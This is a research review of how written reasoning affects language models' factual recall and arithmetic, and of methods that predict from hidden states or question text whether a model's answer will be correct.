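The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of two collections, and the models could not search. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected selection of difficult factual questions. EntityQuestions builds questions by putting names into fixed templates, and they chose four: which company makes a product, which music label represents an artist, who wrote a book, and whom someone is married to. All four have so many possible answers that guessing rarely works.

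Their main measure was pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of *k* tries. They drew *n* = 100 answers to each question. If *c* of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes a correct one is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Averaging over all the questions gives the final score. For a question with two correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 0.02 and pass@50 is about 0.75.

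Accuracy on one try depends on how likely the model is to give the correct answer. Pass@k measures how often at least one of *k* tries is correct, so at a large *k* it shows whether the model can produce the answer even if it rarely does. All three models had higher pass@k with reasoning on, even at 100 tries, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the score nearly doubled. If written reasoning only made fairly likely answers likelier, the models without it would be expected to catch up given enough tries.

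A model that guesses more widely will score higher on pass@k by luck, especially when the answer is a year. The EntityQuestions templates limit this problem, and accuracy on a single try also rose.

Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of simple and complex factual questions shows that reasoning helps with the simple ones. SimpleQA-Verified marks questions that require reasoning or combine several facts, and the researchers found no evidence that these complex questions gained more. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they may not have gained at all. But about 90% of the collection is single-fact questions, so the complex group was small and its results were uncertain. The researchers note that a proper test would need a simple and a complex version of the same question. Their comparison therefore can't rule out an extra benefit for complex questions.

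*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports results on both factual questions and mathematics. Ma and Hewitt compared three open models in normal use with the same models forced to skip reasoning by an empty reasoning section. TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real Google queries) test facts, and MATH contains competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning.

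| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 → 60.1 | 24.6 → 30.7 | 25.9 → 80.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 → 55.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 | 71.6 → 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 65.5 → 64.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B and Olmo each answered about 14 or 15 more trivia questions per hundred correctly when they reasoned first. GPT-OSS-20B gained far more on mathematics, as expected if questions divide into those that need recall and those that need reasoning, but Olmo gained about 14 points on both. The smallest model gained almost nothing on either. The mathematics gains may understate the benefit of working through a problem, because a model with an empty reasoning section can still write steps in its answer.

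### Why reasoning helps a model recall

One possible explanation is that reasoning gives the model more computation before it answers, since it does a fixed amount of processing for each token. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 20.6% of SimpleQA-Verified questions and 45.7% of EntityQuestions questions on one try. With the filler, it correctly answered 26.2% and 55.4%.

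To check whether the model simply works better in its reasoning mode, whatever the text contains, the researchers kept that mode on but included the sentence only once. The model did better with the long filler than with the single sentence, so the extra length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results improved only up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and declined from 4,096 onwards.

One example is a question about the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it restated the question, wrote a plan for a search it couldn't run, and correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

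On nearly the same questions, real reasoning was about 28% and 57% accurate on one try. The filler therefore produced most of the single-try gain, though part of that may come from the reasoning mode. No length of filler matched real reasoning across the full range of tries, which suggests the content of the reasoning matters too.

#### Recalling related facts first

The reasoning listed possible answers or facts related to the question more often than it derived the answer, which it rarely did. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these facts made the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

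To test this, the researchers had a Gemini model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed any that repeated the question or revealed either the correct answer or a wrong answer the model had settled on. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the remaining facts, with reasoning off. This recovered most of the pass@k gain and worked much better than adding meaningless text of similar length.

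Some facts on these lists still mentioned the correct answer in another context, which might have revealed it. The researchers therefore ran a stricter version that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still led to considerably better answers than the meaningless text did.

In another example, the researchers asked the model to name the 10th king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers gave it the list with the 10th king's entry removed.

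This example complicates the distinction between recall and reasoning. Someone who has memorised the tenth king's name can answer at once, while someone who knows only the order of succession can list the kings and count. It is a recall question because the answer can't be derived from the question itself, but the model may have answered it by recalling the list and counting.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

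A model that recalls facts while reasoning may also invent some. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini with search to check each fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every fact was true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could lead to both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different reasoning attempts at the same question. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true ones and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope below 1 suggests that false facts go with worse answers even on the same question. But the accuracies were estimated from limited samples, and random error in the accuracy after true facts also flattens a fitted line. The effect within a question is therefore probably much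 smaller than the overall gap, and some of it may be noise.

Choosing reasoning that contained only verified facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But a system that can search the web to check every intermediate fact could also search for the answer, so the result is more useful for training, where developers could reward models for recalling true facts.

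Longer reasoning doesn't always make factual answers more accurate. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models and found no consistent gain in factual accuracy for most of them (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*). OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much, but its accuracy barely changed. For GPT-5 mini, longer reasoning raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by more than 15 percentage points.

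Many of the new errors were on questions that a model had previously declined to answer. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a computer scientist had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then made up supporting details and became fairly confident in the wrong date. These results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, because Zhao and colleagues mostly compared shorter with longer reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also note that some reasoning can still be better than none.

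### Absent facts and facts that are hard to reach

A model may get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored it but can't produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to where the fact appeared. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question about it, without written reasoning. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task were correct.

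The model counted as able to recall a fact if, without the article, it answered each of four questions about the fact correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the article's order and two reversed it, since a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. So most of their errors were on facts they had apparently stored.

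The test probably exaggerates this gap. A model had to pass only one of two tasks to show that it had stored a fact, but had to answer all four questions correctly to show that it could recall it. The article may also have given clues that helped the model infer the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

Their comparison of which facts reasoning helps recover is more convincing. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that seemed not to be stored. Reasoning also made these models more consistently correct, which is evidence against the idea that it helps mainly by producing a wider range of guesses.

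Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but it directly recalled only 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively. Reasoning added 11.3 percentage points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones. It also helped with questions that reversed the article's order. GPT-5 scored nine points lower on these than on questions in the original order, and reasoning reduced the gap to two points. When models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were generally no harder, so the models seemed to have stored the connection in both directions.

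#### What each kind of failure calls for

Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never stored and has no way to infer. Zhao and colleagues express this limit mathematically. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, and the model's weights contain an amount of information *I* about the correct one. However long the model reasons, its chance of error is at least

1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

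If the model has no information about a person's birthday, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, which gives a minimum error rate of about 88%. This is a lower limit, not a prediction, since random guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The limit falls as *I* grows, so reasoning could still help with facts that the model has stored.

Search removes the limit by bringing in new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find. More reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when the model had a search tool. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and increased the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

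When a model hasn't stored a fact, it therefore needs to search for it, or a developer needs to train the model on more data or build a larger one. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of absent facts fell from 85% in Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. But a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that the model had stored and couldn't recall. The remedies for those errors are written reasoning or training that improves recall.

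Search can also supply a fact that the model has stored but has trouble recalling, so correcting an answer by searching doesn't show that the model lacked the fact. The difference between a missing fact and one that is hard to recall matters most when deciding whether to try reasoning, because reasoning can work only if the model has stored something useful.

### Training a model to recall better

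Developers usually train reasoning on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Ma and Hewitt suspected that this leaves models poor at reasoning about facts. They found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised factual accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points across four models. With the same instruction, three of the models did slightly worse on MATH, but GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points, more than it gained on TriviaQA.

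They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on the TriviaQA test questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which the training hadn't used. On SimpleQA it went from 3.5% to 4.1%, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

The trained model's reasoning didn't look much better. It grew from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and the model often stated the correct answer earlier without giving a deeper argument for it. The training may have made the facts easier to recall without noticeably improving the reasoning.

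Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train three open models to answer factual questions directly, without written reasoning. They excluded test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Across the three models and three of the four datasets, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points on average.

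Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question. Among the Natural Questions items for which none of the 128 was correct, the trained models answered 6–13% correctly. So 128 wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks the fact. The training didn't help on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4–5% accuracy. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and the models produced very few on SimpleQA.

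The trained and untrained models' pass@k scores moved much closer together by 256 tries, which suggests that training mainly raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce. In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, written reasoning kept a clear advantage through 100 tries. The two studies show that, after training, a model may directly answer a question that previously required written reasoning. They used different models and numbers of tries, so they don't show that reasoning can reach facts that training can't.

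### When arithmetic works like memory

Sorting questions into recall and reasoning may also fail because reasoning questions can involve recall. A model could store the answer to 7 × 8 much as it stores the name of a capital city, and then use that answer when working through a reasoning question.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for signs of this by editing the weights of OLMo-2 7B. They estimated how sharply the model's prediction error would change if they shifted its weights in different directions, averaging over about 20 million tokens of text. Directions that many texts rely on have a large average effect, while those that matter for only a few memorised passages have a small one because different passages depend on different directions. They removed the small-effect directions from three layers,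 then measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Performance fell even more on mathematics than on factual recall, and hardly changed on logical reasoning. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but added these to get 220 instead of 260.

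The edit doesn't prove that the model had memorised the sum. Merullo and colleagues point out that precise calculation may depend on specialised directions that few other tasks use. Removing those directions would harm arithmetic even if the model calculated every answer instead of recalling it.

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) offers weaker evidence. Models that had got sums wrong inside word problems did much better when given the same sums on their own, which the paper tentatively attributes to memorised arithmetic. But the test included only sums the models had already got wrong, so some improvement was likely by chance alone.

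Language models seem to do arithmetic in a way that falls between memorising and calculating. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons that four models use for short arithmetic problems. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and so made 158 a more likely answer to 226 − 68. By combining many such rough stored rules, the model can single out the right number without having stored the answer to each problem.

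#### Evidence from the training data

If models handled arithmetic entirely like facts, their answers should depend on training documents that contain those answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in their responses to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

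For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The mathematical answers sometimes appeared in less influential documents in the sample.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence its answers to others that used the same method. For questions about the slope of a line, the influential documents often contained the formula or a program that applied it. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) supports this contrast. It compared models' output probabilities with how often related phrases occurred in the training data, and found the strongest link for factual questions.

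Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents containing the answers to the math questions. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the documents they did find were clearly relevant.

These findings can be compatible with those of Merullo and colleagues. Ruis and colleagues studied complete worked solutions, where much of the text is about choosing and following a method, while the sheep example concerns one addition at the end. A model may follow a general method and still rely on narrow, stored number rules for the individual sums. In that case, a longer explanation would do little to fix an error in the addition, but a calculator would correct it.

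### A label based on what helps

These results favour labelling questions by running a model with and without help, as some researchers already do for search. For a particular model, the benefit of treatment *t* on question *q* is

benefit(*q*, *t*) = P(correct with *t*) − P(correct with a direct answer)

Suppose a model answers two factual questions directly and gets each right in two of ten tries. With written reasoning, it gets the first right in seven tries and the second still in two. With search, it gets each right in nine. The estimated benefit of reasoning is 0.5 for the first question and 0 for the second, and the estimated benefit of search is 0.7 for both. Both questions would be classified as recall, and an accurate prediction of success for direct answers would be 20% for both, so neither prediction would distinguish the question that reasoning helps with from the one it doesn't.

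If the system will give its user only one answer, researchers should base these probabilities on single-try accuracy. A treatment that makes the correct answer appear once in 100 tries expands the set of questions the model can answer, but hardly helps that user.

Measuring how much reasoning improves a model's answer to a question takes more work than labeling the question as recall or reasoning, and researchers would have to repeat the measurement after retraining the model. However, this improvement is a better target for a probe or a text-only baseline than the direction in the model's hidden states that separates the two types, because it is what a routing system is meant to achieve.

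## Predicting from the question alone whether the answer will be right

A system that could predict a model's chance of success both with and without help could decide, before the model starts to answer, whether to help it. Most studies predict only one model's chance of success when it answers in one way. These predictions work fairly well for factual questions but unevenly for mathematics.

### Training a model to estimate its chance of success

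In an early attempt at the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They describe the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and graded every answer. If 20 of the 30 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know", so the ideal output for that question was two thirds.

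They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels at the last token of the question. A probe, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. The table gives the AUROC for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. GSM8K was in neither set of training questions.

| Test questions | After training on TriviaQA only | After training on TriviaQA, arithmetic, code and passages |
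|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone gave good forecasts for arithmetic and weak ones for the other new tasks. Forecasts for GSM8K improved considerably when training covered more tasks, even though none of them involved word problems. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering GSM8K questions, so forecasting whether it would be right meant predicting the result of several steps.

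The model's ranking of questions transferred better than its probabilities did. After training on trivia alone, it was mostly underconfident on other tasks. On arithmetic, it ranked questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were poor. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Once the training included arithmetic, the Brier score fell to 0.042.

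The forecast also responded to information in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and the model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. When they placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the forecast rose to 78%. The training had included no such articles. Comparing the two forecasts estimates how much the article helps, but someone has to find the article first.

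#### The model's own ability or general difficulty

A model could forecast well by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text, using the TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's forecasts averaged 46.3% for questions that only A got right and 40.8% for questions that only B got right. Model B's forecasts averaged 47.7% for questions that only B got right and 40.9% for questions that only A got right.

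The forecasts therefore contain some information about the particular model, but a gap of five to seven percentage points is small for questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. The researchers also trained each model to forecast the other's success. Model B forecast its own results with an AUROC of 0.872, and model A forecast B's results almost as well, at 0.846. For A's results, the two models tied at 0.863. The models had mostly learned to forecast which questions were hard for both of them.

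### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested a much simpler forecast that leaves the model unchanged. For each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed a "correctness direction", the difference between the model's mean activations on TriviaQA questions it answered correctly and on those it got wrong. They used 10,000 separate TriviaQA questions to choose the layer, then applied the direction without adjustment to five new sets of questions.

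Three of the new sets contain factual questions: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a particular Olympic gold medal. The fourth contains arithmetic, from 5 + 2 to problems like 531 × 955, and the fifth is GSM8K. The researchers avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing.

They compared the direction with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained to predict each model's TriviaQA results from question embeddings. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage before answering. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

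| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

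On TriviaQA itself, the text embeddings predicted whether answers would be right better than the direction did for five of the six models. A more flexible classifier using the same embeddings did better than the direction for all six, scoring 0.83 to 0.90. So when new questions resemble the training questions, an operator may not need the hidden states.

The direction's advantage appears when the topic changes. It gave the best forecasts of the three methods for all six models on cities and birth years, and for five of the six on medals. A text classifier can learn which trivia topics a model is weak on, but that helps little in predicting whether the model will be right about cities. The direction seems to reflect something more general, perhaps how familiar the model is with the things a question mentions.

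Some individual cases fit this interpretation. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B gave correctly, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest on the direction. Among those it got wrong, one high scorer was A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*. The model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. A model can be very familiar with a person and still get a date wrong. Familiarity may also explain the weaker results on medals, because those questions name well-known sports and years, with no obscure names to signal difficulty.

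#### A ranking without a usable cutoff

The direction's cutoff transferred less reliably than its ranking. On the city questions, the direction ranked Ministral 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.84. But when the researchers used a cutoff from TriviaQA to predict whether each answer would be right, accuracy was 50.0%. A classifier fitted to the city questions reached 77.4%. Both accuracies presumably give right and wrong answers equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.

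Kadavath and colleagues had the same difficulty with arithmetic. The forecasts put questions in roughly the right order, but the predicted probabilities were off. Anyone using such a direction on a new topic would need some graded answers from that topic to set the cutoff. Finding the direction takes little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got reasonable results from 160 TriviaQA questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540.

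### Why the trivia direction fails on word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that success at recalling facts and at mathematical reasoning may lie along different directions. Numbers as such are not the problem, because the trivia direction predicted success on sums and products about as well as on questions about cities.

Bare arithmetic may be easier to forecast because its difficulty is visible in the question, as when 531 × 955 is compared with 5 + 2. The difficulty of a word problem depends on how many steps the solution needs and how they fit together, which can't be read from any single number in the text. For arithmetic, a baseline that used only the operation and the size of the numbers might do as well as the direction, but the researchers did not test one.

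The test format also made the word problems unusually hard. The prompt for GSM8K showed three solved examples, each with a single boxed number as the solution and no working. The prompt didn't forbid working, but a model following the examples would have to solve the whole problem before writing its first token. Accuracy was only 10.7% to 44.3%.

The best of these results came from DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, a model trained to write out long reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, and its most common answer out of five was correct 88.4% of the time. So the near-chance forecasts apply to models answering word problems without writing out their reasoning, which is not how people normally use them for mathematics.

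The lack of written reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. Kadavath and colleagues' models did write out their reasoning, and training on trivia alone still gave an AUROC of only 0.624 on GSM8K.

#### Information that the direction misses

The hidden states do contain some information about success on GSM8K. A classifier using a direction fitted to GSM8K was right 65–67% of the time, compared with about 50% for one using the trivia direction. Some of the failure may also come from the choice of layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer on TriviaQA was layer 76 of 80, which had an AUROC of 0.50 on GSM8K. Layer 32 had an AUROC of 0.63, but this figure is inflated because the layer was chosen by its result on the test questions.

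Success on GSM8K is hard to predict, even for methods trained on GSM8K. In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the hidden states of two models that can process both text and images. They called a question easy if the model answered it correctly in three separate attempts, and hard otherwise.

Their network learns from whole answers but makes its forecast from the question alone. During training, it assigns a value *V* to the hidden state *s* at every token of an answer. At the last token, the value should match the answer's grade. At every earlier token *t*, it should match the value expected at the next token:

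*V*(*s*ₜ) = γ E[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁)]

Here E is the average over the ways the model might continue, and γ is a discount factor that can give less weight to a grade many tokens away. Information about the grade passes back one token at a time until it reaches *s*₀, the state just after the question. Forecasting for a new question requires only *V*(*s*₀), so the model doesn't have to write anything.

The AUROC on GSM8K was about 0.67 for both models, the lowest of six datasets. On the others, it ranged from 0.71 for StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several inferences) to 0.94 for MMBench (questions about images). The trivia direction's AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 is poor, but methods designed for the task don't do much better on GSM8K. Its problems may be too similar in difficulty for a forecast to separate them well.

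### Probes trained on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics and programming problems, with a separate probe for each model and dataset. The probes read the hidden state at one of the tokens that follow the question and mark the start of the model's turn. The models could write out their reasoning. For most of the mathematics results, a model succeeded if the most common of its five answers was correct, which reduces the effect of luck compared with a single attempt.

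These probes predicted success on mathematics much better than the trivia direction did. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.845 on the competition problems in MATH and 0.784 on GSM8K. A word-frequency baseline reached 0.761 and 0.568, and question length reached 0.68 and 0.59. The probe's advantage was larger on GSM8K because the problems there are all worded similarly, so wording is little help in predicting success. Wording is more useful on MATH, which covers topics as different as algebra, geometry and probability.

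The forecasts also transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another in six of the seven models or reasoning settings that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested. In those six, probes trained on MATH reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K, while probes trained on GSM8K reached 0.63 to 0.77. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the MATH probe was close to chance at 0.515.

The forecasts transfer fairly well between kinds of mathematics but badly from trivia to word problems. The difference in subject is one likely reason, but the models in this study also wrote out their working, and fitted probes can find signals that a difference of means misses. To separate these causes, researchers would need to fit a probe to trivia and test it on the same models solving word problems with written reasoning.

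On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.91. The highest was for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which solved only 14% of the tasks in five tries. The word-frequency baseline reached 0.86 for that model, which means the wording of a task largely predicted whether the model would solve it. Di Cicco's study of code did not include a word-frequency baseline.

### Longer reasoning and weaker forecasts

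GPT-OSS-20B can reason at a low, medium or high setting with the same weights. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted new probes for each setting. The probes' average AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. They conclude that success becomes harder to predict as the reasoning budget grows.

The results are less uniform across individual datasets. The two accuracy figures are for MATH alone, but the average AUROC combines MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The table also includes problems from the AMC, an American school competition, but the average excludes them.

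| Test problems | Number | Accuracy, low → high | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% → 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

On MATH, accuracy rose and the forecasts stayed as good. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model failed only two problems at the high setting. An AUROC based on two failures is nearly meaningless, since each determines half of the score. The falls on AMC and GSM8K are smaller, but they are based on many more problems and need an explanation.

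#### A signal that is no longer linear

Longer reasoning might change the hidden states so that a weighted sum of them no longer gives the forecast. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe. At the high setting, the network's average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. They interpret this as partly recovering the lost signal.

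The whole recovery comes from AIME, where the score, based on the same two failures, rose from 0.375 to 0.858. The neural network did slightly worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and clearly worse on GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680). On AMC, the linear probe's forecasts of the share of correct attempts had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true share, compared with 0.11 for the neural network's. These results give no good reason to think the signal is still present in non-linear form.

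#### Fewer failures to learn from

A probe needs examples of failure to learn from, and a more accurate model produces fewer of them. The AMC training set had 640 problems. If the model failed on them as often as on the test problems, the probe had about 250 failures to learn from at the low setting and about 100 at the high one. The forecasts held up on MATH, where the training set had 6,000 problems and would have included about 480 failures even at the high setting.

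On AMC, the AUROC of the text-only word-frequency baseline fell from 0.692 to 0.625 as the reasoning budget grew. That baseline doesn't use the hidden states, so a change in them can't have caused its decline. Either there were too few failures to train it on, or the remaining failures were less related to the questions' wording. The probe's lead over the baseline also shrank, from 0.10 to 0.07, so the same cause may not account for all of the probe's decline.

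Researchers could test this explanation by discarding failures from the low-setting training data until it contained only as many as the high-setting data. If the low-setting forecasts then became as weak as the high-setting ones, the shortage of failures would be enough to explain the fall.

#### Outcomes that are still open

Whether the answer is right may also depend on steps the model has not yet taken. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right nine times in ten and the other half six times in ten. Any forecast made from the hidden states after the question would then reach an AUROC of at most 0.70, even if it used these exact probabilities, because many failures would fall by chance on the easier questions and many successes on the harder ones.

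*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* gives direct evidence that whether an answer is right depends partly on what happens after the model reads the question. It pairs a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same logic question and compares them 48 tokens in. A probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A prediction from the question alone would give both attempts the same score, so it could do no better than 50%. The study could not establish the same result on GSM8K, where its model was right about 95% of the time.

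This shows that attempts diverge early, but not that they diverge more when the reasoning is longer. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make mistakes and to notice them. The stable forecasts on MATH show that a larger budget doesn't always make success harder to predict. To measure the effect, researchers could collect many attempts at each question at each budget and calculate the best AUROC that any forecast from the question alone could reach. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected five attempts per question from GPT-OSS-20B, which is too few for a precise estimate.

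The existing data therefore count against the non-linear explanation and fit a shortage of failures reasonably well, but they can't show how much of the decline comes from outcomes that were not yet determined.

### Problems that are hard for people

A forecast might rely on how hard a problem looks to people. The AMC problems make it possible to check this because each has a difficulty score calculated from students' results in the competition. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted one set of probes to these scores and another to the model's own success rate.

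The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' difficulty scores, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the reasoning budget grew. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that human annotators' difficulty ratings can be predicted from a model's internal state, on a different set of mathematics problems.

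This doesn't mean that models represent human difficulty better than their own. The students' scores summarise many attempts, while five attempts by GPT-OSS-20B can give only six different success rates, and most questions at the high setting probably have the same rate. Word frequencies alone also correlated at 0.72 to 0.74 with the students' scores, so much of human difficulty is apparent from the topic and wording.

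In practice, the problems that are hard for the model differ from those that are hard for students. At every reasoning setting, the probes fitted to the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' scores did. The probes' predictions also moved further from the students' scores as the reasoning budget grew. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning for problems that students found hard, including many that it could solve reliably. An operator who chose which questions need help by how hard they look to a person would therefore direct effort to questions the model already gets right.

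### Foreseeing the answer but not whether it is right

A model's hidden states can contain a lot of information about what it will do without indicating whether it will be right. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation and then choose an answer. They fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict that choice.

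They used the probe's prediction only when the probe was confident enough, and otherwise let the model finish writing. Across 27 datasets, this cut the cost of running the model by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. But the probes they trained to predict whether the model's multiple-choice answers would be wrong performed close to chance.

Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect an error that the model itself can't recognise. If a model has learned a false fact, its hidden state may look the same as for a true one. That would explain some failures, but it can't be a general rule, because the other studies predict errors well above chance.

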